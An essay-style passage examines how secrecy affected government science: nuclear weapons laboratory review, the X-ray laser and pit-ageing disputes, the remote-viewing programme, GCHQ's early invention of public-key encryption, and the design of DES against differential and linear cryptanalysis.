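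It was harder to correct senior officials' beliefs. In December 1983 Teller wrote to the President's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he told the chief arms control negotiator, Paul Nitze, that a single module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. No one had tested the concept behind this claim in a nuclear explosion. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the programme, drafted letters to correct both statements. He wrote of the desk-sized weapon, "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that Woodruff not send the letters, and Woodruff did not send them.

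GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) complicates this story of suppressed truth. Woodruff met Nitze for about two hours in February 1985 and went through Teller's letter in detail. He had also told the science adviser in writing that two of the three measurements Teller had praised were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, which was close to what Teller had said. The laboratory's official presentations contained many similar claims, and the Livermore scientists interviewed by GAO disagreed about whether the disputed statements were accurate. Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed the head of the CIA in April 1985 using test results that Livermore later found to be wrong, but the programme's leaders believed them at the time. GAO did not rule on who was technically right. It compared Teller's claims with the official presentations, so it could show that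 the two were similar but not that either was sound.

Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*, he later said that the laboratory had forced him out and relegated him to entry-level status. The University of California, which managed Livermore, promised him a suitable position. After the dispute became public, Energy Secretary John Herrington said he backed Teller and wanted scientists to settle such arguments within the laboratory. He complained that opponents of missile defence were exploiting Woodruff's remarks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. This reason for silence was political, and officials could have given it for an unclassified programme too.

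A related dispute at Livermore shows more clearly how classification can keep scientists from correcting public claims. In the spring of 1985 Wood, who did not work on the laboratory's free-electron laser, wrote to the *Wall Street Journal* that the device had recently exceeded 1,000 megawatts of peak power. The Los Angeles Times' *Spate of Highly Publicized Tests* quotes informed observers who thought his figures were greatly exaggerated but could not legally give the correct ones. Andrew Sessler, a physicist on the project, complained to Batzel that security rules had stopped his group from publishing its results.

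The X-ray laser never became a weapon. Galison argues that it rested on doomed assumptions and could not have survived open international review. He may be right, but reviewers with security clearances had also seen its problems, and funding continued because the administration wanted missile defence. In April 1987 the American Physical Society published a study of laser and particle-beam weapons by a panel with access to classified work. According to *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics* in The Scientist, the panel estimated that researchers would need at least ten years just to learn whether such weapons were feasible.

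### Review after testing ended

When nuclear testing stopped in 1992, the laboratories could no longer check their predictions about complete weapons against full tests. Sandia could still test most of its components, but Los Alamos and Livermore had to rely on old test data, smaller experiments and computer simulations. The laboratories responded with much more review. The National Academies committee found that each of the three laboratories took part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about half of these were internal, and about half of the rest, or roughly 200 a year at each, included someone from outside the weapons complex.

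The two laboratories' simulations used different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves under pressure. Agreement between them was therefore stronger evidence than one laboratory running the same code twice, and when they disagreed, they looked for the cause. Since 2008 each director has been able to ask a team at the other laboratory for an independent assessment of the weapons in his care. The team reports privately to him, and no money depends on the result. Directors told the committee that the assessments worked because of these conditions. By contrast, in a design contest for a replacement warhead in the 2000s, each team had to criticise the other's work in front of the officials who would choose between them. Both designs improved, but the contest left lasting resentment, and Congress cancelled the programme before anyone built a prototype.

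The best evidence that outsiders matter comes from a Sandia arming system. Its safety signalling contained a mathematical error that Sandia's staff had missed in several in-house reviews. A reviewer from Britain's weapons establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found the error, and the Air Force made changes. In another case, a person who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons proposed a better way to study ageing plutonium, and both American laboratories adopted it. In both cases, the insiders seem to have shared a blind spot. But the examples came from the laboratories themselves, which are more likely to remember the errors that review caught.

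The National Academies committee also worried that staff were moving between Los Alamos and Livermore and that officials were encouraging them to share codes and methods. This saves effort and spreads knowledge, but makes agreement between the two laboratories less informative.

### JASON and the plutonium pits

The pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, and after 1989 the United States had no plant that could replace pits in large numbers. If pits lasted only a few decades, the government would have to build such a plant soon. Los Alamos and Livermore studied how long pits would last on behalf of the NNSA, and Congress required a review by JASON, according to Lewis (2006).

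JASON examined the work in stages from July 2004. Its panel included the physicists Freeman Dyson and Sidney Drell, neither of whom was building a career at the laboratories. The public summary, *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), describes three sources of evidence: past nuclear tests that used pits of different ages, laboratory experiments on old and artificially aged plutonium, and computer simulations.

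The laboratories compared each weapon's margin, *M*, which is the amount by which its expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs, with the total uncertainty, *U*. In the simplest case ageing reduces the margin by a fixed amount *S* each year and the uncertainty stays constant. The lifetime *T* is then the time at which the margin has shrunk to the size of the uncertainty:

*M*₀ − *ST* = *U*, so *T* = (*M*₀ − *U*) / *S*

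In an invented example where *M*₀ is 3, *U* is 1 and *S* is 0.01 a year, the pit lasts 200 years, and raising *U* to 1.1 shortens its life only to 190. If *M*₀ is 1.2 instead, the pit lasts 20 years, and the same change in *U* halves its life. For a weapon with little margin, the pit's estimated life therefore depends heavily on how the analyst treats errors that were there from the start.

Hemley and colleagues endorsed the laboratories' method and found that most types of pit had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. Earlier estimates had been about half that. Their highest priority was a peer-reviewed check of the low-margin weapons, which they wanted within weeks. The laboratories had largely completed it before the summary appeared. Hemley and colleagues also found that the laboratories had measured plutonium's strength under conditions far gentler than an implosion, so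 the relevance of those measurements was unclear.

This is a good example of outside review working, although JASON mostly confirmed what the laboratories had found. Its review sharpened the analysis where the conclusion was weakest and gave Congress a judgement from people who would not gain from a new factory. No nuclear test has settled the matter since. The closest check is continued study of real and artificially aged plutonium, which has been broadly reassuring. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports that some effects of age began to appear after 2010, but that the plutonium seems to be "aging slowly" and its performance is not currently in doubt.

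The follow-up has suffered from low priority and politics. In a 2019 letter that NNSA (2020) passed on to the Senate, JASON complained that the laboratories had not given ageing studies enough priority over the previous decade, and urged the government to restart pit production quickly. The NNSA now plans to make at least 80 pits a year. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, notes that JASON's latest finding may complicate the case for large-scale production, though JASON still supports having the capability to make pits.

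In July 2026 officials released JASON's two-page summary with the entire text blanked out. The document was marked unclassified, but they cited an exemption for internal government deliberations. The NNSA published the text in August but is still withholding the full report. Scientists outside the government can therefore read JASON's conclusion but cannot check how JASON reached it. They have to trust JASON, which itself had to trust some of the laboratories' data.

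### Remote viewing

Checks were even weaker in government research on remote viewing, the claimed ability to describe a distant place or hidden object by psychic means. The CIA began paying for experiments in 1972, military intelligence took them over, and the work cost about $20 million over two decades. In 1995 the CIA commissioned an outside evaluation from the American Institutes for Research. The institute asked Jessica Utts, a statistician, and Ray Hyman, a psychologist and well-known sceptic, to assess the laboratory results.

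In a typical experiment, someone tried to describe a picture that the experimenters had chosen at random. A judge who did not know the answer then ranked five pictures by how well they fitted the description. By chance, the correct picture would get an average rank of 3. Utts measured the effect as

(3 − average rank) / √2

where √2 is the standard deviation of a random rank from one to five. She found effects of around 0.2, which means an average rank of about 2.7. That is small, but over 400 trials it would be four standard errors away from chance.

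Utts thought that the results matched those from other laboratories and that, by the standards of any other science, researchers had established psychic functioning. Hyman agreed that chance could not explain the recent results and could not find a definite flaw in the experiments. But he would not infer a psychic cause just because he had no other explanation. The project's director had served as the judge, independent laboratories had not repeated the experiments, and flaws in earlier psychic research had often gone unnoticed for years. He also complained that secrecy had kept outsiders from criticizing the work.

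The trials had ground truth in the sense that each had a right answer. But Utts and Hyman could not agree on what it meant to get slightly more right answers than chance would predict, and more trials of the same kind would not have settled the question. The evaluators did agree that remote viewing had never provided information that guided an intelligence operation, and the CIA ended the programme.

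The public and classified research can be roughly compared because Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff, who ran the first experiments, published some of them in *Nature* in 1974. By 1978 the psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann had reported in the same journal that the transcripts contained clues to the order of the sessions, which could have helped the judges match them to the places. Targ and Puthoff disputed this, but critics had obtained the evidence within four years. The classified experiments received far less scrutiny of this kind. Parapsychologists and sceptics have argued in public for more than a century, so secrecy does not explain their basic disagreement. The programme also lasted because it was cheap and had supporters in Congress.

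### Lost skills and recruitment

A closed community that forgets something cannot look it up elsewhere. In the 2000s the NNSA needed more of a classified material called Fogbank to refurbish an ageing submarine warhead. Congress's auditors reported in 2009 that the agency no longer knew how to make it. Workers had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, and the refurbishment ran about a year late.

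According to a later account from Los Alamos, better records might not have been enough. The new workers followed the old process as they understood it and got poor results. They found that the original ingredients had contained an impurity the material needed, and that a modern cleaning step was removing it. Fogbank's original makers had not known the impurity mattered. Factories that stop making a product lose this kind of knowledge even without secrecy, so the long gap in production is the main reason the knowledge was lost. Secrecy made it harder to recover, because no other company or university had kept making the material.

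Congress had already worried about the nuclear weapons workforce. In 1999 a commission led by Henry Chiles, a retired admiral, warned that this workforce was ageing and that the laboratories and plants needed to hire and train successors while experienced staff could still teach them. The commission attributed much of the difficulty to shrinking budgets, doubts about the future of the mission and competition from private employers. The core of the workforce had always been small. Mother Jones (1995) estimated that in 1987, a boom year, only a few thousand people did weapons-related research and only a few dozen were central to it.

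In 2015 the National Academies committee expected that within about a decade Los Alamos and Livermore would have no scientists or engineers with hands-on experience of both weapons design and nuclear testing. The test moratorium caused this loss, but a weapons laboratory has to train its own replacements, while an open field can often find them in other countries or companies.

Direct evidence on recruitment is mixed. The auditors concluded in 2005 that the laboratories and plants were generally recruiting and keeping people with critical skills, although slow security clearances and a shrinking pool of technically trained candidates made this harder. The National Academies committee found that the large experimental facilities and supercomputers built after 1992 had attracted good scientists, partly because they could do basic science there. Galison observes that the people the laboratories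 want from elite universities ask for enough openness to encounter new ideas and publish. The laboratories seem to recruit well when they can offer unclassified research alongside the secret work.

Security can also drive people away indirectly. Lab Manager reported that a 2012 National Research Council study found a "broken relationship" between the NNSA and its laboratories that threatened the quality of their research. The committee attributed it to intrusive oversight that grew out of earlier security and safety problems at one laboratory. Secrecy was therefore one of several causes, and it did damage through inspections and paperwork as well as limits on publication.

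Biological weapons programmes suggest what happens when a government hides a programme's existence as well as its contents. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares several state programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that bioweapons work depends on skills people learn from one another in stable teams, and that keeping a programme covert breaks up those teams. Managers split tasks among separate groups, restricted contact between sites and sometimes chose staff for loyalty over ability. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and still had trouble passing knowledge from one institute to another.

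Her cases also involve poor leadership, political interference and, in Iraq, war and sanctions, so it is hard to say how much of the failure covertness explains. Her sample might also miss covert programmes that succeeded quietly. But her account fits the history of the American weapons laboratories, which were secret but not covert. They could advertise for staff, hire from universities, consult JASON and be questioned by Congress, and a hidden programme can do very little of this.

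## Government cryptography ahead of the open field, 1970 to 1994

American law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone wrote it down, but did not do this for ciphers. In the 1970s, researchers at universities and companies began working on problems that government cryptographers were also studying in secret. British government cryptographers invented public-key encryption before American academics did. Later, designers at IBM, working with the National Security Agency (NSA), defended a cipher against a method of attack that nobody published for another sixteen years.

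### How public-key encryption works

In traditional encryption, two people have to share a secret key before they can exchange secret messages. In the 1960s armed forces had to produce keys in vast quantities and deliver them safely, and every new radio added to the work. With public-key encryption, the recipient makes a pair of related keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the recipient can decrypt it.

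The best-known version is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. Suppose a recipient picks the prime numbers 3 and 11. Their product is *N* = 33, and (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20. She chooses a public exponent *e* = 3 and works out a private exponent *d* = 7, which she picks because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. She then publishes 33 and 3. To send her the number 4, someone cubes it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

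4³ = 64 = 33 + 31, so the encrypted message is 31

The recipient raises 31 to the power 7 and again keeps the remainder. Because 31 is two less than 33, she can use −2 in its place:

(−2)⁷ = −128 = (−4 × 33) + 4, so the message is 4

This works because the remainders of successive powers repeat at least every 20 steps, so a number raised to the power 21 leaves the same remainder as the number itself. To find *d*, an eavesdropper needs to know the 20, and to find the 20 he needs the two primes. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to recover such primes from their product in a reasonable time.

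### Non-secret encryption at GCHQ

In 1969 the military asked James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), to look at the problem of distributing keys. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, Ellis recalled that he had assumed, like everyone else, that the sender and recipient must share a secret. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report. Its unknown author had proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line, so that an eavesdropper could not make out the speech, and then subtract the noise. The speaker did not need to know anything about the noise.

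Ellis wondered whether the same thing was possible with written messages. In an internal report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, he proved that it was. He imagined three enormous tables available to everyone, including the eavesdropper. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in the first table and sends the entry, *x*, to the sender. The sender looks up *x* and the message together in the second table and sends back the entry, *z*. The third table is arranged so that looking up *z* and *k* gives the message. If the entries are in random order, an eavesdropper who has seen *x* and *z* can find the message only by searching, which for a 100-bit message means up to 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Nobody could build such tables, but any cipher is equivalent to some table, so the proof showed no logical obstacle to a practical version.

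GCHQ took Ellis's idea seriously. According to Cocks (2008), in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, the chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but could not think how to implement it, and several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful. Clifford Cocks, who had left a doctorate in number theory at Oxford, joined GCHQ in September 1973. About six weeks later his mentor mentioned the idea to him as a curiosity, and Cocks solved the problem. *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999) quotes him as saying the solution took no more than half an hour.

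Cocks described what is essentially RSA in a memo dated 20 November 1973, *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. The main difference is that he used *N* itself as the public exponent, so in the example above the sender would raise 4 to the power 33. The answer happens to be 31 again. He estimated that an eavesdropper would need about *N*^(1/4) steps to find the primes, or around 10²⁵ for a 100-digit *N*.

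Cocks told his old school friend Malcolm Williamson, who had also just joined GCHQ. Williamson did not believe it and spent an evening looking for a flaw, but instead of finding one he came up with a second method. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974) has the sender and recipient each raise the message to a secret power and then undo their own step, which takes three transmissions. Williamson later found a simpler method, in which both sides know a number *x* and a modulus *q*. One picks a secret *a* and sends the remainder when *x*ᵃ is divided by *q*. The other picks a secret *b* and sends the remainder for *x*ᵇ. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power and takes the remainder again, which gives both the remainder for *x*ᵃᵇ to use as a key. With *x* = 5, *q* = 23 and secrets of 6 and 15, they send 8 and 19 and share the key 2.

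This was good work by a very small group. The episode also fits the earlier calculation about shared blind spots, because people at GCHQ had tried for three years and a newcomer with different training succeeded almost at once. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says that some of those who had tried thought the idea was crazy, and that not knowing how many had failed helped him. GCHQ could recruit him partly because it was one of the few employers that wanted people to do something close to pure mathematics.

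### The open discovery and what followed

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, introduced the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, without a working example. In November they published the key-exchange method that Williamson had already found. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described RSA in a technical memo in April 1977.

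GCHQ's lead was about six years for the general idea and nearly three and a half for RSA. Its lead on key exchange is less certain. Cocks dates Williamson's simpler method to the autumn of 1974, two years before Diffie and Hellman published theirs, but Williamson did not write it up until August 1976, three months before theirs appeared. GCHQ did not announce this work until 1997, and it chose which papers to release, so some scepticism was reasonable. It later published scans of Ellis's and Cocks's original papers, which closely match the retyped versions it had released first. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

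The academics soon went beyond what GCHQ had done. Encryption without a shared secret creates a new risk that an impostor will send out her own public key under someone else's name. Ellis had noticed in 1970 that an interceptor might pose as the recipient, and this worried GCHQ when it considered using the system. As late as December 1977, Ellis found that many people thought the danger might rule out the system.

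Diffie and Hellman proposed digital signatures, which use a key pair in reverse. In the RSA example, the owner of the private key can sign the number 4 by raising it to the power 7, which leaves a remainder of 16 on division by 33. Anyone can cube 16, get back a remainder of 4, and conclude that only the owner could have produced the signature. Cocks's method could also have produced signatures, but neither he nor Williamson mentioned them in their memos. Ellis was years ahead on encryption, and had remarked of Diffie and Hellman's first paper that they were where he had started in 1969. But according to Cocks, Ellis learned from that paper how to solve the authentication problem.

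Open researchers also made mistakes that GCHQ had not. In 1977 Hellman and Ralph Merkle proposed a system based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. This is very hard in general, but easy if each number is larger than the sum of all the numbers before it. The recipient would start with an easy list and disguise it by multiplying every number by a secret factor and keeping the remainder after division by a second secret number. Ellis wrote that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated the idea. In 1982 Shamir showed how to defeat the disguise, so the open field had corrected its error within about five years, and everyone else could learn from it.

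Other people found weaknesses in careless uses of RSA. For example, if someone encrypts the same message for three recipients who all use the public exponent 3, an eavesdropper can recover it without finding any primes. Johan Håstad published an attack of this kind in 1985. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1984 how to prove that breaking a cipher was as hard as solving a particular mathematical problem. In 1985, Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed using elliptic curve arithmetic, which allowed much shorter keys.

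Open researchers also improved the estimate of how hard factoring is, on which the security of Cocks's method depended. In 1994 about 600 volunteers, sharing the work over the internet, factored a 129-digit number into two primes in about eight months. By the formula in Cocks's memo, this would have taken about 10³² steps, far more than all their computers could have managed. But mathematicians had published much faster methods since 1973. Anyone still relying on the 1973 estimate would have chosen keys that were too short.

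What GCHQ did during these years is less clear. Ellis deliberately left specific applications out of his history, so the agency may have done more than is publicly known. But when Diffie visited him in 1982 and asked how he had invented public-key cryptography, Ellis said, "you people did much more with it than we did."

### Whether GCHQ could have used its discovery

Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that GCHQ never understood the significance of its discovery. There is some evidence for this. The agency's managers at first ruled out a patent because it would reveal the method and nobody knew whether an algorithm could be patented. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted to publish GCHQ's work to block them, but his managers overruled him. Singh thinks the managers failed to see how important computers would become, and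 Cocks readily admits that he did not foresee it either. The company that sold RSA products was bought for $200 million in 1996.

The managers did have a good engineering reason for not using the system at once. Raising large numbers to large powers takes far more computation than an ordinary cipher. Ellis had wanted to save money on distributing keys, and the special hardware would have cost more than it saved. In August 1976 Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key. (The released text allows 25 milliseconds for each basic step, which would make it nearly four days, so he must have meant microseconds.)

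Even at five minutes, the method could still have been useful for sending keys for ordinary ciphers, which Ellis had described in 1970 as a very profitable use, since 1,600 bits is enough for many of those ciphers. Williamson concluded that GCHQ could build a system with the technology of the day, and that special hardware would easily reach telegraph speeds. Cocks later said that the technology of the 1970s was "not up to the job". Both were probably right, since Williamson was considering whether the system would work, while his managers had to decide if it was worth the money.

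The commercial history supports the managers on this point. The academics had published everything by 1977, and any company could have built a product, but the first commercial products appeared only around 1985. Cocks lists the STU-III, a secure telephone for the American government, among these products. Crypto-Gram (1998) calls it the first military device to use public-key cryptography. The open field had many more people and still needed eight years, so GCHQ can hardly have wasted a decade by not building something in 1974.

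Williamson also wrote that he had come to "doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption" because he could not prove that his method was secure. He hoped that open research on the complexity of calculations might help, but regretted that he lacked the background to understand the relevant papers. He described a way to get more key from fewer transmissions, but suspected a flaw and asked whether any reader could find it. In an open field he could have put these questions to hundreds of mathematicians, rather than the perhaps few dozen potential readers inside GCHQ, most of whom knew no more complexity theory than he did.

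Singh notes that government researchers can always read academic papers, while academics cannot read theirs. A closed community can therefore draw on both bodies of work, but its members need the time and training to use what they read. Cocks told Chalkdust that he learned of RSA only when he came across an article in *Scientific American* one lunchtime. As chief mathematician, he funded research posts at universities and helped set up an institute in Bristol where academics spend half their time on GCHQ's problems. He also thought GCHQ had an advantage over universities, because people there would share a half-finished idea without caring who got the credit.

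GCHQ's mission probably mattered as much as its computers. Public-key encryption is a convenience for a government, which can already distribute keys through couriers and a chain of command, but it is nearly essential for a customer and an online shop that have never met. GCHQ existed to protect official communications and had no reason to look for commercial uses. That was consistent with its job, but its secrecy meant that people with other uses for the method had to wait for Diffie and Hellman.

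In the mid-1980s the agency nearly published the story, partly to win new customers' confidence. It dropped the plan during the row over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of former intelligence officer Peter Wright. By then the mathematics had been in textbooks for years, so secrecy protected very little.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The other case began in the United States in 1973, when the National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect unclassified data. According to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the bureau's successor, NIST, the first request drew no suitable designs, but IBM answered a second request in August 1974 with a cipher it had developed mainly for banks. The NSA evaluated the cipher and recommended changes. The bureau published the full specification for comment in March 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

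DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits the block into two halves and mixes them in 16 rounds. If *m*ᵢ is the half that enters round *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the part of the key used in that round, the next half is

*m*ᵢ₊₁ = *m*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *f*(*k*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ)

where ⊕, called XOR, compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The function *f* combines the half-block with key bits, using XOR, and feeds the result six bits at a time into eight substitution boxes, or S-boxes. An S-box is a fixed table that replaces six bits with four. The S-boxes matter most because everything else in DES is linear, and without them anyone could find the key by solving simple equations.

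IBM had changed the S-boxes while the NSA was reviewing the design. Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM team, told a public workshop that he had done so to meet a security requirement he had not known about, but he did not say what it was. Some critics suspected that the NSA had planted a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let it read everyone's messages.

The critics also complained that the key was too short. There are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, and Diffie and Hellman argued in 1977 that a machine with enough chips would soon be able to try them all. The bureau replied that the standard was adequate for its expected life and would be reviewed every five years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that took an average of four and a half days to find a key. NIST puts the machine's cost at about $130,000, while Levy, in *Inkwell*,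 puts it at a bit more than $200,000. Levy also says that officials gave him the strong impression that the NSA had underestimated how widely people would use DES.

The critics were right that the key was too short and, as far as anyone has been able to tell, wrong about the trap door. They could work out the danger of a short key from the price of chips, but to judge the S-boxes they needed to know what IBM was defending against. In the terms used earlier, IBM and the bureau had published the object but withheld the method.

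### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM was defending against differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a way he has chosen and studies how the difference changes on its way through the cipher. The trick is that the key drops out. If two inputs *a* and *a*′ both meet the same key *k*, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*a*′ ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *a*′

so the attacker knows the difference between the two values entering an S-box even though he knows neither value.

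A small S-box shows what he can do with this. The one below takes four bits to four bits, and is in fact the first row of the first S-box in DES. There are eight pairs of inputs that differ by 1011:

| Pair of inputs | Outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0000, 1011 | 1110, 1100 | 0010 |
| 0001, 1010 | 0100, 0110 | 0010 |
| 0010, 1001 | 1101, 1010 | 0111 |
| 0011, 1000 | 0001, 0011 | 0010 |
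| 0100, 1111 | 0010, 0111 | 0101 |
| 0101, 1110 | 1111, 0000 | 1111 |
| 0110, 1101 | 1011, 1001 | 0010 |
| 0111, 1100 | 1000, 0101 | 1101 |

A full difference table has one row for each possible input difference and counts how often each output difference occurs. In the row for 1011, four of the eight pairs produce 0010, and the other four produce 0101, 0111, 1101 and 1111, one each. An attacker who sends in pairs with this difference can therefore predict an output difference of 0010 and be right half the time.

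He can also learn about the key. Suppose he feeds in 0000 and 1011, the box adds an unknown four-bit key to each, and the outputs differ by 0111. Only one pair in the table, 0010 and 1001, gives that difference. Adding the key to 0000 gives the key itself, so the key must be one of those two values, and a single pair of messages has ruled out the other fourteen of the sixteen possible keys.

An attacker on DES sees only the output after all 16 rounds, not the output of each S-box. He looks for a pattern of differences that is likely to survive from one round to the next, and multiplies the rounds' probabilities together. When a pair of encrypted messages ends with the difference he predicted, he assumes that it followed the pattern and uses it to narrow down the key bits in the last round. He is sometimes wrong about a pair, but with enough pairs the correct key bits turn up most often.

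Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives the numbers for the best pattern. It involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, and requires their outputs not to differ at all. The chance of this in one such round is

(7/32) × (4/32) × (5/32) = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found ways to skip the first and last few rounds, so that the pattern has to hold for only twelve rounds, of which six involve S-boxes. The chance of six successes is (35/8192)⁶, or about 1 in 2⁴⁷·². (This treats the rounds as independent, which they are not quite.) The attacker therefore needs roughly 2⁴⁷ messages. Each is 8 bytes long, so the total is

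2⁴⁷ × 8 = 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes

Coppersmith uses the slightly larger figure of 2⁴⁷·² and gets more than 1.2 × 10¹⁵, so he says the attack needs "more than 10¹⁵ bytes" of text.

Differential cryptanalysis of DES requires chosen plaintexts, so the attacker must get the victim's own machine to encrypt messages he picks. A machine encrypting a million bits a second would need nearly 300 years to encrypt enough of them. Trying all 2⁵⁶ keys takes more encryptions, but the attacker can do them on his own computers without the victim's help. Differential cryptanalysis was therefore a great theoretical achievement but not a practical threat to DES.

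### IBM's defence and its silence

Don Coppersmith, who helped design the S-boxes at IBM, writes that by 1974 the team knew about differential cryptanalysis, which they called the "T attack", and chose the S-boxes to resist it. One of their rules was that for any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs could produce the same output difference. This gives an attacker at most a one in four chance at each S-box the attack involves. Other rules increased the number of S-boxes involved. For example, if two inputs differed in one bit, the outputs had to differ in at least two, so that a small change would spread.

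With most patterns, the attacker faces an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round, or about 26 over 16 rounds. A one in four chance at each gives him less than one chance in 10¹⁵ overall. This limit does not apply to the pattern with three neighbouring S-boxes, and IBM added a special rule to make that pattern as unlikely as possible. Biham and Shamir still used that pattern. The designers had identified the best line of attack some sixteen years before anyone outside published it.

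IBM kept the rules secret because they would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith writes that "after discussions with NSA, it was decided" that disclosure would weaken the American advantage in cryptography. He does not say who decided, though writers often say that IBM kept quiet at the NSA's request. He also does not say whether the NSA knew about the attack before IBM did. Tuchman's remark about a new security requirement suggests that the agency may have had a part in it, but he could have learned of the requirement from his own team.

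Coppersmith was defending his own work and says he has strong opinions about it, but his claim that IBM knew about the attack doesn't rest on his word alone. Anyone can check that the published S-boxes follow the rules he lists. In 1976, several Stanford researchers, including Hellman, Diffie and Merkle, worked out some of these rules from the S-box tables without knowing their purpose. Biham and Shamir also found that DES became much weaker when they replaced its S-boxes with random ones. IBM is very unlikely to have arrived at such good protection without knowing about the attack.

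### Linear cryptanalysis

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, a cryptographer at Mitsubishi Electric in Japan, published another attack on DES, called linear cryptanalysis. It uses simple equations between the input and output bits of an S-box that hold for either more or fewer than half of the inputs. In the four-bit box above, the XOR of the second and third input bits equals the XOR of the first, third and fourth output bits for 12 of the 16 inputs. A perfectly unpredictable relation would hold for 8.

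An attacker can chain such equations through the rounds until he has one that links the message, the encrypted message and some key bits. The bias shrinks at every step. If the final equation holds with probability ½ + *ε*, he needs about 1/*ε*² messages to detect the bias. Matsui needed about 2⁴³, which corresponds to a bias of roughly one in three million. At 8 bytes each, these messages total 7 × 10¹³ bytes, in line with Coppersmith's figure of about 10¹⁴ characters.

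Linear cryptanalysis needs a sixteenth as many messages as differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker only has to know the messages rather than choose them. In 1994 Matsui used it to break the full DES cipher in 50 days on a dozen workstations. He had generated the messages himself, and collecting that many from a real victim would still have been a huge task.

IBM had partly protected DES against this attack. Under one of the rules that Coppersmith lists, XORing some of an S-box's input bits should predict any single output bit only about half the time. But the rule did not cover combinations of output bits, and Matsui's best equation uses one. It compares one input bit of the fifth S-box with the XOR of all four output bits, which agree for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs. Coppersmith says that a stronger rule covering such combinations would have helped, but that as far as he remembers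 it was not among the criteria.

IBM's team probably did not know about linear cryptanalysis in 1974. They had worked hard to protect DES against an attack that turned out to need 2⁴⁷ messages, so they are unlikely to have ignored one that needed fewer, when defending against it only meant checking some more combinations of bits. It is harder to tell whether the NSA knew. It may not have, or it may have known and said nothing, either to keep the method for its own use or because the 56-bit key already made exhaustive search the easiest attack. The design of DES is consistent with all of these explanations.

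The lead in differential cryptanalysis does not seem to have carried over to linear cryptanalysis, at least at IBM. Matsui published the linear attack about three years after differential cryptanalysis became public, and it similarly follows a statistical bias through the rounds. IBM's designers had known the differential method for almost two decades by then. Coppersmith describes linear cryptanalysis as very recent, although he might have felt obliged to do so even if he had met it before. If he was being straightforward, a handful of people with a long head start had missed an attack that open researchers found soon after they learned the differential method.

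### The cost of the silence

The secret took sixteen years to rediscover partly because few people were looking. According to NIST, there were very few cryptographers outside military and intelligence organisations in the 1970s, and little academic study of cryptography. DES changed this because it was public and important, and a generation of researchers learned cryptanalysis by trying to break it. The NSA had therefore helped to create the community that would rediscover the secret, even though one of its employees had warned in 1977 that publishing cryptography might break export rules.

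Biham and Shamir began their work in 1988. At a conference in 1989, Shamir showed an attack on an eight-round version of DES, at first without explaining the method. The first full accounts appeared in 1990, one by Biham and Shamir and another by Sean Murphy, who had used the technique against the Japanese cipher FEAL.

The banks that relied on DES got a sound design without having to understand it. They were fortunate that IBM and the NSA shared their interests, at least on the S-boxes. Those interests may have differed on the key length, but outsiders heard the same assurances about both and could not tell which to believe. Suspicion of a trap door lasted for more than fifteen years, and IBM could not answer it without revealing the attack that the S-boxes were designed to resist.

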